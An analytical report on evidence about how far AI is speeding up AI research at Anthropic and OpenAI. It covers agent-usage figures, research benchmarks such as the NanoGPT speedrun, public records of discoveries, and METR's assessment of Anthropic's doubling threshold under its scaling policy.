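Anthropic plans to publish these figures regularly. Later readings would be much more informative than the first two if the company keeps the same tasks, weights and raters. If it switches to a better model as the rater, it should also use that model to re-rate the old documents.

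### Agent hours and OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's evidence, announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities.

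OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) found the company's account unusually detailed for a leading AI company, but noted that OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

The most quoted figure comes from OpenAI, which recorded 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in mid-August, up from less than one before June. This is good evidence that OpenAI's staff were handing over far more work than in the spring, but it is a poor measure of what the agents achieved. An agent that takes ten hours to finish a task adds five times as much to the total as one that takes two. A better model could therefore reduce the figure, and agents that get stuck could increase it.

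A few enthusiasts could also account for much of a company's total. A chart from OpenAI's post, reproduced by Willison (2026), is more useful because it shows how much the median researcher uses coding agents each day. The median rises only if use spreads to ordinary researchers. Willison, who writes about programming with AI, took the chart as a sign that coding agents took off at OpenAI in 2026.

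Agent hours are a poor way to compare companies. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If they ran around the clock, they did the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour workdays each day, or about 17 for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. That is more than five times OpenAI's ratio, but it does not necessarily mean that Anthropic has automated five times as much research. The companies may differ in how they count agents waiting for experiments to finish and in which staff they include.

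OpenAI also reported that people intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, according to Help Net Security's September coverage. This fits OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, but the word "intern" could suggest more independence. Researchers can't leave an agent to work for days if they have to intervene several times in an afternoon.

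### Whether agents are succeeding more often

More agent hours would be less impressive if agents were not getting better at the work. In his September essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on tasks from its own research as flat. This seriously challenges the expectation that performance at work will improve as fast as test scores, especially since OpenAI had an incentive to show progress.

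A flat success rate can hide improvement if people give better models harder work. In a hypothetical example, staff give agents 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones in the spring, and the agents succeed at 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. By the autumn, the mix is 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, and the agents succeed at 95% and 50%. The overall success rate is 68% both times, although the agents have become much better at both kinds of task. Comparing tasks of the same length, such as four hours, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because staff may also choose harder tasks of that length.

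The success rate also includes tasks that agents completed with human help. If 70% of tasks succeed and people step in on 80% of those successes, agents complete only 14% of all tasks alone. If people later step in on only half of the successes, that figure rises to 35%, although the success rate hasn't changed. If agents attempt three times as many tasks at the same success rate, they also finish three times as many. Naam's reading is therefore better evidence against rapid improvement in what agents can do than against rapid growth in how much work they do.

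Anthropic used a Claude model to judge whether Claude Code sessions clearly succeeded without correction from the user. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Staff also corrected Claude or took over from it less and less often. This is substantial progress if the quality of the judging stayed the same. However, Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rates over short periods. A user who quietly gives up may also look satisfied to an AI judge.

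The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different work and define success differently. Anthropic counted coding sessions, in which success may mean fixing a crash, while OpenAI's results concern research tasks. Quoting only one company's results gives a misleading picture of how fast agents are improving at real work.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement, which is harder to automate than coding. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. For each one, Anthropic showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview, which came out about five months later.

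The 64% figure covers only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so it does not mean that Claude usually has better judgement. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the AI judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is the more useful result, although it also depends on the AI judge. A small improvement in judgement could matter more to research than a large increase in the amount of code.

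### From activity to progress

These records all indicate that a great deal of work inside Anthropic and OpenAI moved from people to AI in 2026, but they don't establish that the companies' models improved faster as a result. If the remaining human work or a shortage of chips holds research back, the share of AI-written code, the number of agents and the automation index could all rise without progress speeding up. Anthropic had already found that human code review was becoming a bottleneck, and that its staff were producing far more ideas than it could pursue.

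Records of activity are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. In early 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so AI assistance can't have been the main reason the company's models were improving. By August 2026, AI was involved in nearly all of the work, so it could have been a major cause. To find out whether it was, researchers need to compare the records with measures of what the work achieved, such as efficiency gains or the capability of the next model.

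Outsiders could do some of this if they had enough access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees'. They could rate a sample of tasks without relying on Claude. They could also check whether results improved fastest on the teams that handed the most work to Claude, though that pattern might arise because the best teams are the most eager to use AI.

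## Research tests for AI systems and public records of discovery

Outsiders see only the internal records that AI companies choose to publish, but they can partly check tests in which an AI does a piece of research alone. They can also partly check public records of results, such as contest records, solved problems and reported security flaws, which might show whether discoveries have become more frequent since AI began to help.

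### Speeding up training code

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

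Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it does not mean that the company can now train its models 52 times as fast. If a program runs for 100 minutes and 98 of them are waste, an engineer who removes the waste makes it 50 times as fast. The same engineer might gain only 2% on a program that experts have tuned for years.

The comparison between models is more useful, because they all started from the same code. But it's hard to say how much human work 52x represents, since the human benchmark stops at 4x. If every factor of 4 took four to eight hours, a person would reach 52x in about 11 to 23 hours. A person would probably need longer, because the easy improvements come first.

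In a less narrow test, Anthropic asked teams of Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they recovered of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

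### What an automatic score does for an AI

An automatic score lets an agent try many ideas and keep the best. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will work, and a scoring program can identify it. Without the program, an agent that can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones has only a 10% chance of submitting one that works. People can use the same program, but they can't make 20 attempts as easily. Developers can also use such scores to train models by reinforcement learning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to verify, such as optimising code.

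A program may also miss part of what makes work good. METR reports in its *Notes* that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs.

Like other benchmarks, these tests stop being informative once models reach the top of the scale. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, and AI systems' scores on it rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Tests with a pass mark stop being useful even sooner, because a model that barely passes gets the same result as one that passes easily. The training-code task has no pass mark, but its scores will also level off eventually, because code can't run faster than the hardware allows.

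A model can score high on such tasks and still have large gaps elsewhere. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5, released three months after Mythos Preview, was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

### Unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that no program can score. They gave the agents the main questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could control its personality traits, and the other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is becoming less accurate. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' work.

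Some AI developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. The reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

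Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, and separate credits for chips. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their chips, and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. The authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a score of 1.

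The agents' main weakness was judgement. The one studying personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways to build the detector from the model's internal workings, failed, and concluded that none could work, which one human reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool, it had similar problems but spent the whole budget in just over two days.

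Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the papers seem to have been bad enough that bias is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

The result is much stronger evidence against full automation than against a large speed-up. A researcher who checked on the agent every morning could have told it to abandon a dead end and still saved weeks of engineering. The experiment also measures agents' ability at only one point in time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, which would begin to show how fast agents are improving at this kind of work.

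### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the model must reach a fixed score at predicting text. Because the chips and the target stay the same, faster training must come from better methods or software. The contest therefore measures algorithmic progress directly, though on a model far smaller than those AI companies now sell.

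Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. In April, METR (2026) used Claude Code to help classify every record by how original the idea was and where it came from. Techniques taken from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by a further factor of 1.6. The first 20 records mostly caught up with published research, so the steep early progress is not evidence that people were making discoveries unusually fast in 2024.

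Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but recent human records were not very different. One agent found that the training code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The list does not show how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

In July, METR (2026) reported an experiment of its own in which it did count the failures and the cost. It started six models from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 each for model use and chips. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

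METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% gain, which would make the agents considerably less cost-effective than people. But the estimate relies partly on interviews with only two contributors. It leaves out the cost of their chips, while experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. METR also thinks its agents ran experiments inefficiently.

Agents may also have memorized the answers. When METR started agents from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements it had memorized from later records. METR left those runs out of its main results.

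The AI company Prime Intellect got more impressive results on a version of the contest that counts training steps and restricts which parts of the method contestants can change. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in spring 2026. The better one needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. For its later *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the company tested 18 models from a starting point of 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Fable 5 took nearly three times as long as Opus 4.8 to reach its best result, but it was also ahead after 24 hours, when it had closed 41% of the gap and Opus 4.8 had closed 16%.

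Prime Intellect's agents had more room to improve because they started well behind the best known method, while METR's started close to it. AI companies' own training methods are probably more like METR's starting point, so large gains from a weak baseline are little evidence of how much agents speed up frontier research.

### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for faster progress in three fields. They plotted public records of discoveries and checked by eye whether the lines became steeper around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might become visible. Epoch AI, by contrast, ran a formal test on capability scores. AI agents collected and analysed the data for the METR paper, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

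The count includes all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, so it doesn't leave out work by people who used AI without mentioning it.

Discoveries of security flaws showed the clearest acceleration. The table covers two widely used pieces of open-source software (cURL, which transfers data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts it), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The fourth column is the 2026 count, scaled to a full year, divided by the 2025 count.

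| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | 2026 pace relative to 2025 | Share crediting AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8x | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11x | at least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8x | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5x | 1% |

The increase extends beyond trivial flaws. At cURL, the number rated above low severity rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a sharp rise in high-severity and critical flaws across the industry around late March, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. In general, though, METR found less acceleration among more severe flaws. According to the security firm VulnCheck, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by 10% from the second half of 2025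 to the first half of 2026, while all disclosed flaws rose by 45%. Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so this gap could still narrow.

Mathematics probably accelerated too, but METR could not establish by how much. Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to their main preprint server in July 2026, up from 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025. More papers may not mean more important results, however. Counting solutions to fixed lists of famous problems is a stricter test, but there are few solutions to count. By mid-August, AI had helped settle one problem and half of another on Ben Green's list of 100, as well as the Jacobian conjecture from Stephen Smale's list. Mathematicians had previously solved just under two of Green's problems a year.

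The solution rate for the much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős rose more clearly in 2026. But it also rose in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for the earlier rise.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on algorithms. They cover two training-speed contests (NanoGPT and one for image recognition), text compression, the chess program Stockfish, two measures of progress on mathematical optimisation problems, and the theoretical number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices. Stockfish's rating is one of the better measures because testers play every version on the same machine against the same opponent. It has risen by about 50 points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent speed-up.

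Three of the seven series contain no new results from 2026, which weakens this evidence. The compression record dates from October 2023, the matrix record from 2024, and the latest figures for one optimisation series from 2025. Even so, METR was surprised, because researchers had reported many cases of AI improving algorithms.

### What public records miss

The result for algorithms matters most for the speed of AI development, but it comes from the field where companies have the most reason to keep discoveries secret. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had made one part of the code for its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Improvements like this don't appear in any of METR's seven series. Anthropic also limits Fable 5's help with developing frontier models, so outside researchers may be making less progress with AI than the company's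 own staff.

A discovery rate also depends on how many people are looking. If the number of people searching for security flaws grows from 100 to 250, and each still finds three a year, the total rises from 300 to 750, an increase as large as Microsoft's. METR suggests that heavy spending on AI searches, or on ordinary searches by worried companies, could explain much of the rise in discovered security flaws. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing them. Some of the rise may also be temporary, since AI is searching a large stock of old code for the first time.

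Researchers would have to divide discoveries by the hours or money spent on them to separate productivity from effort. METR's NanoGPT study, a rare attempt to do this, found that the human effort needed for each 1% gain had stayed roughly constant since January 2025, but the finding relies on rough estimates of how long each contribution took.

AI can also make discoveries easier to report. A mathematician who uses it to write up old notes may publish more papers without proving anything new. People may also report minor software flaws that they would once have ignored. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Discovery dates are also unreliable. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, warns that the site records when a problem's status changed, which may be decades after someone solved it. To avoid this, METR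 used the publication year of the paper that Bloom cites for each solution, but still considers the resulting dates very weak evidence.

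## METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI. The assessment is the best evidence so far that AI is changing the pace of AI development. But Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence behind the conclusion, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

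### Access and redactions

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He added that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them. A more realistic concern than money is that METR needs the companies' goodwill to get access, which might discourage it from being too critical. Its record suggests that it is still willing to criticize them. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic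 still gave METR unprecedented access three months later.

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

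METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine it. So experts would probably still disagree about the size of the acceleration even if Anthropic published everything. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that a stronger case exists than the one it could print, but METR's own description is more cautious.

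### The estimate and its range

METR's main estimate is that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic progressed about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did on average from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3. It is less sure how much progress has sped up on broader tasks that are harder to specify. The estimate appears in METR's executive summary, which is available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

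Most of the METR staff who worked on the project hold this view, but some disagree. The team did not initially expect a doubling. METR explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. To overcome both, a company would probably have to increase some other input very fast. The team's earlier scepticism makes it less likely that METR found an acceleration because it was looking for one.

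The most important figure METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The next table converts these factors into points, assuming the old pace was 13.6 points a year, the rate Anthropic fitted to its models up to Opus 4.6.

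| Factor | What it represents | AECI points a year | Time to make two years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low value that METR would not find surprising | 18 | 18 months |
| 1.5 | Lower end of the AECI interval | 20 | 16 months |
| 1.9 | AECI estimate | 26 | 13 months |
| 2.8 | Upper end of the AECI interval | 38 | 9 months |
| 3 | High value that METR would not find surprising | 41 | 8 months |

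The two ranges measure different kinds of uncertainty. The confidence interval covers the scatter of models around the fitted lines, but not the possibility that the index contains the wrong tests. The range from 1.3 to 3 is a judgement based on all the evidence METR saw, including what it could not publish, so it is reasonable for that range to be wider.

The AECI interval also extends further above 1.9 than below it, which often happens when researchers divide one uncertain number by another. For example, if the new pace is exactly 26 points a year but the old pace of 13.6 could be wrong by 3.5 points in either direction, Anthropic's speedup could be as low as 1.5 times (26 ÷ 17.1) or as high as 2.6 times (26 ÷ 10.1).

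### What goes into the AECI

Anthropic built the AECI by adapting Epoch's software and adding its own tests. According to *epoch ai*, a page of notes that covers Epoch's role in testing Mythos Preview, the index draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so AECI scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch's.

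This kind of index can place two groups of tests on one scale only if some models have taken tests from both. If few have, the index could place the whole group of internal tests too high or too low. That error would badly distort a comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. It should distort a comparison of Anthropic's present with its past much less, provided that its old and new models took mostly the same tests. If the old models took mainly public tests and the new ones mainly internal tests, the same error could look like a change in the pace of progress.

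The estimated acceleration also depends on the date chosen for the break. In the spring, moving that date by about ten weeks more than doubled Anthropic's own estimate. METR had another half-year of models to work with, which should make its estimate steadier.

### Models 2, 3 and 4

Some of that extra data came from models the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic gave METR these codenames and uses different ones internally. METR also mentions a much older model called Unreleased 2022.

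Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report and said it had no plans to release the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model that is never released is worse for public records than one released late, because it never appears on the chart, even if researchers inside the company used it every day to build the next model.

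With the three recent models included, a single jump at Mythos Preview became an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's scores, and the estimate of the acceleration rose. The system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with that model, had put the acceleration at 1.7x. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

The change from 1.7x to 1.9x is small. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, it adds less than three points to the fitted line by the end of the year, about half the amount by which Mythos Preview exceeded the old trend. Data points at the end of a line affect its slope most, so a small error in the scores or dates of Models 3 and 4 could account for much of the difference. Even without those two models, the published estimate was well above 1.

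Forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that companies can also run their models with vastly more compute than a customer can afford. Outsiders with access to the same model would therefore still not be able to use it as much as the company does.

### Training compute

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic has been buying more chips for years, and that growth already accounted for part of its earlier pace. Compute could explain the higher pace only if it had started growing faster than before.

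If training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing 4x a year, and algorithmic efficiency kept growing at that rate, training compute would have needed to grow 64x a year to double the overall pace.

Anthropic's public accounts roughly support METR's conclusion. Anthropic's estimated spending on compute for research, training and internal use rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. If training compute had grown 5x a year instead of 4x, the overall pace in this example would be only 8% higher. Even if cheaper chips had turned that spending into 8x growth, the pace would be 25% higher. METR had much better data, because Anthropic showed it how much training compute went to each area.

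The finding covers the compute used to train models, but provides little evidence about the compute researchers use to try out ideas. An unusually large increase in experiments could speed up algorithmic progress without any contribution from AI. METR lists factors other than AI in Anthropic's research among the reasons it could have overestimated the acceleration.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

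METR estimates that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace has doubled, other causes account for 20% of the increase, so without AI Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. AI then makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2).

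Anthropic can therefore be progressing twice as fast as it used to, even though AI has not yet doubled its progress compared with what it would achieve today without AI. If AI caused only 50% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing 1.3 times as fast as it would without AI. That factor would reach 2 only if AI caused the entire increase.

Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI. The public parts are evidence against training compute as the explanation, the extent to which staff use AI, and interviews and surveys that suggest AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. This evidence is consistent with a figure of 80%, but also with 60%. Ruling out training compute leaves other explanations, and staff who use AI all day are not well placed to judge what their company would have achieved without it.

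The timing suggests that AI did not cause all of the acceleration. Scores began to rise faster in late 2025, but in February 2026 Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D by the company's own index. METR accepts this and thinks other causes probably played a large part at the beginning. AI's contribution then grew.

If the total pace stayed near 2 while AI's contribution grew, the original causes must have weakened. This could easily happen if a company discovered a better training method, made rapid gains for a few months while applying it everywhere, and then ran out of easy applications just as AI became more useful. Alternatively, the original causes may not have weakened, and the pace may still be rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again, which it lists as a reason its estimate may be too low.

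### The 12x polls

The 12x productivity gain that staff reported in October's informal Slack polls is the most dramatic number in the assessment and among the least reliable. METR treats the poll answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because a gain for individuals is not the same as a gain for the company.

The question is hard to answer carefully, and probably few of the people who chose an option in Slack thought through what each multiple would mean. Redwood Research suggested interpreting Anthropic's earlier figure of 4x to mean that the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much. At 12x, the staff would have to do more than two weeks of work in an eight-hour day.

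Individual answers could also differ widely from the average. If nine people answer 4x and one answers 84x, the mean is 12x. The poll covered users of the most capable internal model, who may also be the people who gain most from AI.

The increase from about 6x with Mythos 5 to 12x in October is somewhat more useful than either number, since similar people probably exaggerated in similar ways both times. But a 12x uplift for researchers would speed up Anthropic's overall progress by much less than 12x, for the reasons given in "Models of how automated research changes the pace".

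### Assistance, autonomy and bottlenecks

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work still contributes little. According to McCandlish, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. This agrees with Anthropic's automation index, in which Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area by August.

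The distinction affects how much faster research could become. As long as a researcher has to choose each experiment and judge its result, her attention limits how many experiments are worth running. If agents could choose experiments and judge results well, the limit would be the number of chips. METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role, but the public summary does not describe them.

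METR also looked for anything that would stop Anthropic's models from improving further over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them. It concluded that there is a substantial risk of progress accelerating further.

METR's conclusion about bottlenecks is probably the least secure of its main findings. METR revised its understanding of the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic provided more detail, and it is not confident in its current view. An outsider with eleven weeks of access could easily overlook a constraint that the company's engineers will discover only when they reach it. Anthropic's redactions also prevent other experts from looking for anything METR missed. The conclusion is a good reason not to assume that a bottleneck will soon slow Anthropic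 down, but it is weak evidence that none will.

### Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace

A factor of 2 has a special meaning at Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if:

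- it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to its research; and
- the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached this point. In its risk report, published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga paraphrases this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. If anything besides AI has also sped up progress, this comparison gives a lower number than a comparison with Anthropic's past pace.

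Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version of the same report, which it gave to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated the speed-up behind one of the company's leading indicators as 1.97. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as roughly two than as less than two.

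METR is right about this. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, while the uncertainty in any such estimate is tens of per cent. Anthropic believed the number was probably too high, so "not yet" may have been its honest best guess. But the public couldn't know how close the estimate was to the threshold, or how unsure Anthropic was. In November, METR told the public that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

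METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

Anthropic's later statements moved closer to 2. The table includes figures from the system cards for Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz quotes, and Haiku 5.5.

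| Date in 2026 | Document | Statement about the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Not yet a factor of 2 |
| August | Private risk report | Just below 2, though more than 2 is plausible |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| October | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Early November | Prospectus for investors | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold |
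| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 overall, and 1.9 on the AECI |

These figures do not establish a rising trend, because "at least 1.5" is a minimum, the 1.9 includes models that the 1.7 left out, and the August estimates rely partly on other indicators. If anything, they show how far a company's public figures can differ from its private ones at about the same time.

Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy's wording supports her in that Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, and the increase only has to be *plausibly* due to AI, which is easy to satisfy if METR puts AI's share at about 80%. Against her view, 1.9 is slightly less than 2, and the policy compares the present with the fastest sustained pace before AI mattered, not with an average. If that pace was 15% above METR's baseline, a factor of 2 becomes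 1.7.

Anthropic would do better to act as if it had crossed the threshold than to wait for proof. The lower end of the AECI interval is about four fifths of the estimate. If the interval kept the same proportions, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the whole interval was above 2, which would be too late for an early warning.

McCandlish said only that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and that "it's hard to say exactly how much". On the day METR published, he promised that the company would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands relative to the policy.

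### Can outsiders rely on METR's conclusion?

McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a sensible reason to withhold a training method but a weaker one to withhold the size of an effect. The redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz would like Congress to read the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A second group of experts could also check METR's reasoning confidentially, without publishing anything that helps competitors.

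One doubt about the assessment that doesn't depend on the redactions is that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025. If a normal pace would have been 25% higher, the AECI factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. But Anthropic's earlier pace does not look slow compared with the industry's. METR's main baseline starts in March 2024, around when the best public models began to improve almost twice as fast on Epoch's index. Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 AECI points a year was also close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch found for the public frontier, although the two scales don't match exactly.

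The tests are a more serious problem, because the AECI consists largely of tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic wrote or chose most of them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility in the spring that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to independent tests. A constant amount of optimisation would raise every score without changing the measured pace of progress. Optimisation could therefore explain METR's result only if Anthropic did much more of it for these tests after October 2025 than before.

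Automation could produce this change without anyone intending it. AI agents are most useful for research when a computer can score their attempts, so a company that gives them more work may improve fastest on the skills its index measures. METR allows for this by limiting its estimate to well-specified tasks. It also saw signs that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in what models can do in the real world. Kinniment and colleagues, who used evidence from public models instead of Anthropic's index, likewise conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. An acceleration on well-specified tasks therefore seems likely to be real, but this evidence does not show that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at everything.

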